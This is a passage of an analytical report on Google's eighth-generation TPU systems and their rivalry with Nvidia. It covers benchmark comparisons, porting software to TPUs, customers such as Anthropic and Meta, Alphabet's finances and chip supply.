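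Google's size advantage is greatest in training. A TPU 8t pod connects 9,600 chips and peaks at 121 exaflops, about as much as 48 NVL72 racks. Tom's Hardware puts the limit for a single NVLink network at 576 accelerators. Nvidia also sells a larger system, a 40-rack supercomputer according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, but ordinary data centre networks connect its racks.

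### The first independent test of a TPU

In September 2026, SemiAnalysis published the first third-party inference results for Ironwood. It compared the chip with Nvidia's B200 and B300, which are from Blackwell, the generation before Rubin. All three ran Qwen3.5 397B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, with 8-bit numbers. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The chips handled both prefill and decode, without speculative decoding.

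The headline result is that Ironwood delivers up to 50% better performance per dollar. This comes from a test with 256 requests at once, in which each user received about 20 tokens a second:

| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per chip | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |
| Ironwood's advantage in tokens per dollar | – | 50.4% | 96.0% |

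Ironwood was only 5% faster, so nearly all of its advantage comes from its lower estimated cost. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* puts that cost at $1.03 per chip-hour for Google. The published results imply about $1.21 for an outside buyer, compared with about $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300.

These are estimates of what a large AI company pays to buy and run the chips, not rental prices. A customer who paid the same hourly rent for Ironwood as for a B200 would get only 5% more tokens and would wait longer for each answer to begin.

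Ironwood's cost advantage shrinks when users want faster answers. At 100 tokens a second per user, Ironwood cost $0.181 per million tokens, 19% less than the B200 and 34% less than the B300. The implied hourly costs suggest its throughput at that speed was about 14% below the B200's. When SemiAnalysis compared the chips by the time to complete a whole response, Ironwood was 8% cheaper than the B200 at 20 seconds, but the B200 was cheaper at around 30 seconds.

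The choice of model and settings also favoured Ironwood. Google picked Qwen3.5 as the first model to optimize for its new software and spent hundreds of engineering hours on it. Ironwood has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, and SemiAnalysis says Nvidia still leads for customers who accept the small loss of quality from 4-bit numbers. The inputs were random, so the test did not measure how well each system reuses cached prefixes, which is essential for agents. The inputs were also only 8,000 tokens long, far shorter than the contexts TPU 8i Max is meant for.

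Nvidia did better when SemiAnalysis compared Ironwood with a stronger Nvidia setup, the GB300 NVL72. This rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs ran prefill and decode on separate chips. Google also separates them for Gemini, but the version for outside customers was not ready. The GB300 delivered about 30% more performance per dollar at medium response times, and the two systems were close at short and long ones.

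That comparison used Google's own cost for Ironwood. At an outside buyer's cost, the GB300's lead would grow to about 50%. SemiAnalysis expects Ironwood to catch up within months once the missing software is ready.

### What can the results say about the new generation?

There are no independent results yet for TPU 8i, TPU 8i Max or TPU 8tx, but SemiAnalysis plans to test TPU 8i against Nvidia's chips, using 4-bit numbers for both. Some early results exist for Nvidia's Rubin. In July 2026 CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, published results for a pre-production NVL72 running DeepSeek R1. Ibarra and colleagues analysed these results but could not verify them.

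By their estimate, Rubin produced tokens at about two thirds of the cost of the older GB200 NVL72 when each user received up to 100 tokens a second. At 200 to 250 tokens a second, Rubin's tokens cost a third as much as the GB200's. Nvidia advertises a tenth of the cost, based on a different model and longer inputs. CoreWeave's most dramatic charts exaggerate the benefit of the new hardware because they compare Rubin with a GB200 running software from 2025.

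If TPU 8i comes close to the 80% gain in performance per dollar that Google claims over Ironwood, its improvement at moderate speeds would be similar to Rubin's gain of about 50%. TPUs could then keep their cost advantage over Nvidia. At high speeds, Rubin's threefold gain would be much larger than the gain Google claims. This comparison is rough because the tests used different models, and the CoreWeave results already include separate prefill and speculative decoding, which outside TPU customers lacked in September.

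### CUDA and TorchTPU

Many customers choose Nvidia because their software already runs on its chips. CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs, includes compilers, libraries and many finely tuned kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on the chip. vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source programs for serving models, usually support new open-weight models on Nvidia's chips from the day they are released.

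Even with CUDA, Nvidia's customers sometimes have to rewrite code for new chips. Ibarra and colleagues note that kernels for Hopper, the generation of the H100, did not run on Blackwell. Blackwell's kernels do run on Rubin, although engineers still have to tune them for top speed. Customers will have to rewrite kernels again for the next generation, Feynman.

Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch rather than CUDA, so Google is competing with CUDA mainly by trying to make PyTorch work well on TPUs. Its first attempt, in 2020, required developers to mark parts of their code for the compiler and was often slow to compile it. A later tool, TorchAX, translated PyTorch into Google's own framework, JAX, but the extra layer caused many problems.

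TorchTPU, which Google developed with Meta, lets developers use a TPU as an ordinary PyTorch device. Google released it as open-source software on 20 October 2026, so customers no longer need access to the private test version that SemiAnalysis used. According to *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026), developers can often move a model to a TPU by changing "cuda" to "tpu" in the instruction that selects the device. PyTorch can then run each operation immediately, which makes errors easier to find, or compile the whole model so that it runs faster.

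There is good evidence that ordinary models will run on TPUs. Simpson reports that TorchTPU supports about 450 basic operations and that the team ran the 5,000 most downloaded models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Some of Google Cloud's largest customers already use TorchTPU in production. But making a model run fast is much harder than making it run, and Simpson acknowledges that the one-line change will not deliver a TPU's peak performance.

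To get closer to that peak, customers may have to change three parts of their systems.

**Kernels.** A company that has written its own CUDA kernels needs TPU versions. It can write them in Pallas, Google's language for TPU kernels, or in Helion, a PyTorch language that can produce Pallas code. Many Pallas kernels that Google wrote for its older software should work with TorchTPU after small adjustments.

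**Model dimensions.** Ironwood multiplies matrices on a grid 256 units wide, and the compiler pads any narrower matrix with zeros. Llama 3 8B has an attention head dimension of 128, so its attention calculations can use at most half the grid. OpenAI's gpt-oss has a head dimension of 64 and can use at most a quarter. Nvidia's chips work on smaller blocks and waste little capacity on either model. A developer can choose dimensions that fit the grid better when designing a new model, but a customer with an existing model has to rely on special kernels.

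Serving software written for GPUs may divide a model in a way that doesn't suit TPUs, and small choices about memory can have large effects. In one case SemiAnalysis reported, the software had reserved far too much space for the fixed-size summaries in Qwen3.5's linear attention layers. Correcting this freed about 76 gibibytes of HBM and raised output by 18% in a test with 64 requests and long answers.

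A large AI company can afford this work because a 20% saving on thousands of chips pays for many engineers. A company that rents eight chips probably cannot, and will get better value from whichever system already runs its model well.

### Nvidia's answer to long contexts

Google puts more of the same hardware in each TPU 8i Max package, whereas Nvidia has tended to use different hardware for different parts of the job. In September 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill with plenty of computing power and less memory bandwidth. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) called it a "game changer" for inference. Rubin CPX is not among the five kinds of rack that Nvidia now lists for the Vera Rubin platform.

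That list does include a rack of Groq 3 chips, the LPX, which Nvidia recommends alongside an NVL72 for models with trillions of weights and contexts of a million tokens. Nvidia projects that this combination will deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt. But the longest context in that projection has 400,000 tokens in its cache, so the projection does not support the recommendation for a million tokens. Google has not published any test of TPU 8i Max at a million tokens either.

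Nvidia also has an advantage in storing the caches of idle agents. An NVL72 has up to 54 terabytes of ordinary memory attached to its CPUs, or 750 gigabytes per GPU. Each CPU shares a 1.8-terabyte-a-second link with two GPUs. If that speed is the total for both directions and the two GPUs use the link equally, a GPU could reload the example model's 164-gigabyte cache in about 0.4 seconds.

The same transfer would take about 2.6 seconds over the kind of link that connects TPU 8t to its host. Google has not described TPU 8i Max's host link. If it is similar, fetching a cache from the host would take longer than on Rubin, so TPU 8i Max would need the extra HBM more than Rubin does.

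### Does TPU 8tx catch up with Nvidia on confidential computing?

TPU 8tx mostly gives TPU customers what Nvidia's customers already had, including those who rent Nvidia machines from Google. It could improve on Nvidia's systems in how the host and the accelerator exchange data, because direct access to protected memory should be faster than the buffered transfers that Asad and Grunseid tested on Blackwell. But nobody outside Google has measured this, and Nvidia's newer Rubin may not have Blackwell's limits.

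The size of the protected system is another possible advantage. A TPU 8tx pod reportedly has 1,152 chips, but Google has not said whether one confidential job can use them all. In January 2026, Nvidia promised that Vera Rubin would provide protection across all the CPUs, GPUs and NVLink connections in an NVL72 rack. Google has not made a similar commitment for the links between its TPUs, so Nvidia has the stronger public claim for models that need many chips.

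Nvidia also has an advantage with customers who do not want to depend on Google, because Nvidia makes the protected GPU and certifies it as genuine even when it runs in Google's cloud. An AI developer that competes with Gemini might prefer the GPU for this reason, even if the TPU were cheaper.

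## Who buys TPUs, and does the launch change Google's rivalry with Nvidia?

Google has about 100 outside TPU customers. One of them, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has committed to more than a million chips. For Nvidia, the bigger change came earlier in 2026, when Google began selling TPU systems for use outside its own data centres. The November systems may bring new kinds of customers to that business from 2027. But they don't increase the number of chips Google can get, and Nvidia still sells far more.

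### From Google's own services to a product

For years, Google used TPUs mainly for its own products, such as Search, YouTube and Gemini. In 2018 it began renting them to customers, who could use them only in Google's cloud. According to SemiAnalysis, Ironwood is the first TPU generation that Google both rents and sells to compete for other companies' inference work.

In April 2026 Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that it would sell TPU hardware to selected customers (MarketBeat, 2026). It recorded the first revenue from these sales in the June quarter. By September, Google had three ways of making money from TPUs, which Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, described at an investor conference. They were rental through Google Cloud, direct sales to customers with their own data centres, and sales through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone (IEEE ComSoc,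 *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*).

Google is also beginning to supply other cloud companies. Oracle will offer TPUs on its cloud from 2027, and Kitson notes that it will be the first large competing cloud to do so. Google has a similar agreement with Crux AI, an AI infrastructure provider (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*).

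Google sells TPUs as part of an assembled system, which Kurian described as hardware, compilers and other system software, and optical networking. Selling them together makes sense because a TPU is of little use without the network that joins it to others. But it also means that a customer cannot easily mix TPUs with another company's parts, as it could with ordinary servers.

Renting TPUs suits customers with short-term needs, such as a university that needs 64 chips for a month. A company that runs the same models all day for years may save money by buying them, provided it has the electricity, liquid cooling and staff. Buying also appeals to companies that want to keep data on their own premises.

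### Who are the customers?

When he announced the new systems, Vahdat said Google had "nearly 100" TPU customers, including frontier labs, trading firms, retailers and universities. Less than two weeks earlier, Kurian had told investors that Google had "100 significant TPU customers". Neither figure shows how much each customer buys, so a university with a few dozen chips may count the same as Anthropic.

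Anthropic's orders are much larger. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic had committed to more than a million TPUs by November 2025, buying roughly 400,000 and renting the other 600,000 from Google Cloud. It uses them mainly for training but also for inference. SemiAnalysis expects Anthropic's use of TPUs to overtake that of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, by 2029.

Kitson reports that, according to regulatory filings, Anthropic has since agreed to buy up to $150 billion of TPUs between 2028 and 2031. The dates suggest that most of this would come on top of the first million chips. If Anthropic spent the full amount evenly over those four years, it would pay Google $37.5 billion a year, about a third of what Morgan Stanley expects Google to earn from selling TPUs in 2028.

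Relying this heavily on one customer is risky for Google. If Anthropic ran short of money or moved its work to other chips, Google would have to find other buyers for an enormous number of TPUs. Google is also an investor in Anthropic, so a bad year for Anthropic could reduce both Google's TPU orders and the value of its stake. Anthropic also depends on a supplier whose Gemini models compete with its own.

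Google's other well-known customers have disclosed much less. Kitson names Oracle, Meta and Apple, and Tom's Hardware mentions Meta's "recent move to TPUs", but neither gives a number of chips. Apple had used TPUs well before Google offered them for sale. In 2024 it reported training the server version of its language model on 8,192 TPU v4 chips. Oracle, unlike Meta and Apple, will mostly pass the computing power on to its own cloud customers.

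Meta's adoption is the most informative because Meta has more alternatives than most buyers. It designs its own AI chips and is also buying a gigawatt of AMD systems, yet it still wants TPUs, so they are probably competitive for at least some of its work. Meta may also want leverage in its next negotiation with Nvidia. The size of its TPU order would help show which reason matters more, but neither Meta nor Google has published it.

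### What do TPU sales earn?

Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.71 billion in the September 2026 quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its operating income roughly tripled to $11.12 billion. For the June quarter, Pichai (2026) reported revenue growth of 82% in *Q2 2026 earnings call*.

Alphabet does not publish TPU sales separately. Kurian called them "a meaningful contributor" to revenue growth but said the vast majority of revenue came from Google Cloud Platform, the ordinary cloud business. He called growth without TPU system sales "very, very strong".

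Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak forecast TPU system sales of 0.3 gigawatts in the second half of 2026, 3.2 in 2027 and 4.2 in 2028, according to IEEE ComSoc. (The industry often measures large orders by the electricity the machines need.) He expected revenue of $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028, or about $26 billion per gigawatt.

At that price, sales in the second half of 2026 would come to about $8 billion. If half of that fell in the September quarter, TPU systems brought in about $4 billion, or 13% of Google Cloud's revenue. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 77% instead of 103%. This estimate fits both of Kurian's descriptions, but it depends on one analyst's August forecast, and Google may not have split deliveries evenly between the two quarters.

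Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary of Alphabet's July call with investors, reports that management expected only a small part of the revenue from TPU sales to come in 2026 and much more in 2027. Management also warned that the sales would put short-term pressure on Google Cloud's margins.

Nowak's figures help explain that warning. He assumed a gross margin of 30%, so Google would keep 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the hardware. Google Cloud had an operating margin of 36% in the September quarter, even after also paying for research, sales staff and administration. Each TPU system sold would therefore lower Google Cloud's average margin, even though it would add to total profit.

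However, Google gets its money much sooner when it sells a TPU than when it rents one out. The buyer pays for the chip, the building and the power, whereas with a rental Google pays for them at the start and recovers the money over several years.

Alphabet has good reason to want the cash. It spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the September quarter, 21% more than its operations brought in (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). That made its free cash flow, the money left after such spending, negative. Alphabet also sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes that quarter.

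Alphabet plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, up from the $180 billion to $190 billion it planned in April. It had spent $132 billion by the end of September, which leaves $63 billion to $73 billion for the last quarter. Most of the money goes into AI data centres and model development. MarketBeat reported in April that Alphabet expected to spend more in 2027 than in 2026.

Some of this spending is hard to reverse. Alphabet's quarterly filing includes $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). That total covers the whole company, not just TPUs. With this much committed, Alphabet is relying on continued growth, and selling TPUs to outside customers is one way to spread the risk.

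### Several chips or one?

Google now offers more versions of its hardware at once. According to Kitson, Vahdat argues that purpose-built hardware brings greater benefits than a single chip for the whole market. Tom's Hardware reports that Google's modular approach can deliver specialized systems "in a matter of months rather than years".

Google was already announcing a new TPU generation about once a year, with Trillium in May 2024, Ironwood in April 2025 and the first two eighth-generation chips in April 2026. It had also released two versions of the fifth generation, TPU v5e and TPU v5p, in 2023. Kitson and Peddie both describe a move away from a two-year cycle, which makes the change in pace look larger than it was. The new development in 2026 is that Google made two further systems from chips it had already designed. According to Peddie, Vahdat expects the pace to increase again.

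Specialization can save a company of Google's size a lot of money. By the earlier calculations, the better-suited of the two April chips is 25% to 32% faster when arithmetic or memory bandwidth limits speed. If Google needed $10 billion of a less suitable chip, one that did 25% more work at the same price would reduce the bill to $8 billion. The $2 billion saving would more than cover the cost of designing an advanced chip, which is typically hundreds of millions of dollars. If Google needed only $500 million of chips, it would save $100 million, and a single chip for all tasks would probably be cheaper.

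That calculation supports the split between TPU 8t and TPU 8i better than it supports the November systems. TPU 8i Max has the same balance of compute and memory as TPU 8i, and TPU 8tx has the same silicon as TPU 8t. Their advantages are in packaging, networking and security. Those changes should be much cheaper to make than a new chip, so they don't need to bring in as much money.

More versions also create costs:

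- **Google has to divide its supply.** From 100,000 TPU 8i chips, it can build 100,000 ordinary TPU 8i packages or 50,000 TPU 8i Max packages. If it misjudges demand, one system will sit idle while customers wait for another.
- **It has to test and maintain more combinations.** The four systems use two families of host processor and two network layouts. A fault in the AMD hosts of TPU 8tx, for instance, might never appear on the Axion hosts of TPU 8t, so Google has to look for it separately.
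- **Customers who buy systems need support for years.** Google can retire an unpopular version from its own cloud, but a bank that has installed it will still expect spare parts and security updates.

Sharing silicon reduces the first two problems. Google can decide late in production how many TPU 8i chips to pair up, which it could not do with two unrelated designs. Much of the chip-level software should also carry over.

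The wider range also makes choosing harder for customers. A company that once chose between renting a TPU and renting a GPU now has to choose among four TPU systems, none of which has a published price. If it buys the wrong one, it may be stuck for several years with hardware that suits its work poorly.

Other companies are also pursuing this strategy. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would release four of its own chips about six months apart, including two specifically for generating text. Kitson points out that Nvidia is also diversifying by developing its own CPUs and using Groq's technology for inference.

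### Who makes TPUs?

Google designs the TPU's architecture but relies on partners to turn it into a chip that a factory can make. A partner may supply ready-made circuits, such as those that drive the network links, and oversee production. Google developed TPU 8t with the American company Broadcom, as it had earlier generations, while the Taiwanese company MediaTek reportedly took the lead on TPU 8i, according to heise online. If so, the supply of TPU 8tx depends on Broadcom and that of TPU 8i Max on MediaTek.

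Google may gain a third partner, the American chip designer Marvell, with which it agreed in August 2026 to develop custom chips for TPU systems. Hart (2026), in *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon*, reports that Google gave Marvell a warrant, the right to buy shares at a fixed price, for about 59 million shares at $206.58 each. Marvell probably gave the warrant to Google, since chip suppliers sometimes reward large customers this way for placing orders, and a supplier would have less reason to expect such a reward from its customer. If so, the $12.2 billion in Hart's headline is what Google could pay for Marvell shares, not the value of its chip orders.

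According to Heise online, dividing the design work among several partners strengthens Google's negotiating position. If Broadcom asks for too much, Google can move the next design to another partner. But extra design partners do little to increase production, because TSMC makes the main dies for both April chips, apparently with its 2-nanometre process. TSMC also manufactures for Nvidia and several other AI chip designers. Google's partners all need memory and advanced packaging too.

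According to Kitson, Vahdat would not say whether the suppliers that Google plans to add will include MediaTek or Marvell.

### What can new versions add while chips are scarce?

Quartz and Kitson both reported that Google has already committed all its current TPUs. Customers who order TPU 8i Max or TPU 8tx will therefore compete for chips with customers of the ordinary versions. Until production grows, Google can benefit from the new systems only by getting more work or more income from each chip.

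TPU 8tx has a better chance than TPU 8i Max of earning Google extra revenue. A hospital or government agency that cannot legally put its data on an ordinary TPU would be a new customer, and it may pay extra for the protection. TPU 8i Max uses two chips to do what two ordinary TPU 8i chips can already do fairly well. Google could charge more for it where floor space is scarce, but elsewhere it might earn just as much by selling the two chips separately.

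New customers could also make Google less dependent on Anthropic. Fifty banks that each spend $200 million a year would bring in $10 billion a year, and they would be unlikely to cancel all at once. Google might reasonably accept a slightly lower profit per chip in exchange for that stability.

According to Statementdog, management said in July that Google allocates TPUs first to developing its most advanced AI, then balances its other internal needs against outside demand. While selling some of its scarce chips, Google was also using other companies' computing capacity, including SpaceX's, at a higher cost to serve large cloud customers in the short term.

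Google may want to win customers now, even if it has to rent capacity for a year or two, because a customer that installs TPUs and builds its software around them may keep buying them for a decade. The plan works only if supply catches up. Morgan Stanley's forecast assumes that it will, since selling 3.2 gigawatts in 2027 would be more than five times the annual rate it expected for late 2026. If production grows that quickly, the November systems will arrive at about the right time, but otherwise many customers will be unable to get TPUs despite the wider choice.

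### Other companies' AI chips

Google is the most established of several large companies that design AI chips to depend less on Nvidia. The table summarizes the position of four others, based on IEEE ComSoc's account from autumn 2026.

| Company | Chip | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium | Third generation reaching volume production; ahead of Microsoft in outside sales |
| Microsoft | Maia 200 | Launched in January for Microsoft's services and OpenAI's models; seeking outside customers |
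| Meta | MTIA 300 to MTIA 500 | First of four in production by mid-year; mass deployment of the most advanced planned for late 2027 |
| OpenAI | Inference chip developed with Broadcom | First deployment planned for the second half of the year |

At least one of these chips is close to Google's TPU 8i on paper. Microsoft's Maia 200 has just over 10 FP4 PFLOPS and 216 gigabytes of HBM, while TPU 8i has 10.1 PFLOPS and 288 gigabytes. Microsoft launched Maia 200 three months before Google introduced TPU 8i.

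Google's lead is clearer in sales. Kurian told investors in September that Google's TPU business was more than twice the size of the next-largest cloud company's chip business, which is probably Amazon's. The claim is plausible given Anthropic's orders, but no one can check it because he did not explain whether he meant revenue, chips or computing power, or whether he counted TPUs that Google uses itself.

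These companies are often one another's customers. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Nvidia's chips as well as on TPUs, and was reportedly in talks to rent Microsoft's. Using several kinds of chip helps protect a large AI developer against shortages and high prices. A big TPU order also does not necessarily replace an Nvidia order, because the developer may want every chip it can get.

### Has the rivalry with Nvidia escalated?

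A Reuters report carried by Dunya News described the launch as Google "stepping up its challenge" to Nvidia, which is a fair description of Google's year. In 2025, companies that wanted AI hardware in their own buildings would rarely have considered Google. By November 2026 they could ask Google for a quote, and Oracle's cloud customers would soon be able to rent TPUs. TPU 8tx could extend the competition to banks and government agencies. Nvidia already offered them confidential computing, which Google's cloud TPUs lacked.

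The launch itself is weaker evidence, and it gives companies no reason to cancel Nvidia orders today. Both systems reuse existing chips, neither has a price, and neither will be available before 2027.

Alphabet's share price does not settle the question either. The shares rose by more than 3% in early trading on 9 November, according to the same Reuters report, which does not attribute the rise to the launch. Eastmoney's *谷歌Q3营收1276亿美元 AI烧钱更猛了 现金流亮红灯* (2026) gives a price of $293 after Alphabet's October results, which values the company at about $3.6 trillion. A 3% rise is therefore worth more than $100 billion, about four times the gross profit that Morgan Stanley's figures imply for all TPU sales in 2027. Two repackaged systems probably did not add that much.

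The shares had also fallen by nearly 12% on 29 October, the day after Alphabet reported that Google Cloud's revenue had doubled. Investors evidently had worries other than demand for TPUs. Eastmoney reported that Alphabet's revenue, adjusted earnings and free cash flow were below expectations, and that the company planned to increase capital spending further. Some of the rise on 9 November may have been a recovery from that fall.

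Nvidia remains much larger. Its data centre business took in $51.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025. Almost a year later, all of Google Cloud, including its storage, databases and office software, took in $30.71 billion in a quarter. Even Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2027 comes to $21 billion of TPU sales per quarter, about 40% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in that 2025 quarter. This comparison leaves out the many TPUs that Google uses itself or rents out, so it understates how much AI work runs on TPUs, but it is the right one for judging how the two companies compete in selling hardware.

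Google is also one of Nvidia's customers. Heise online reported in April that Google would be among the first to get the Vera Rubin NVL72, and in September Kurian listed Nvidia's GPUs first among the three types of chip Google offers. Many cloud customers do not want to move their software off Nvidia's GPUs, and Google would lose them if it offered only TPUs.

Nvidia made its best-known public response in November 2025, after press reports that Meta was considering TPUs. It said it was "delighted by Google's success", pointed out that it still supplied Google, and called itself "a generation ahead of the industry". The claim to be a generation ahead is harder to defend after SemiAnalysis' tests, in which Ironwood often produced tokens at a lower cost than Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

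As long as customers want more AI chips than the industry can make, Google can sell every TPU without taking sales from Nvidia. Competition from TPUs is more likely to affect Nvidia's prices first. A customer that can run its models on TPUs can credibly push Nvidia for a discount without buying any TPUs. If supply catches up with demand, Nvidia could also lose sales, because customers could choose the cheaper system instead of whichever one is available.
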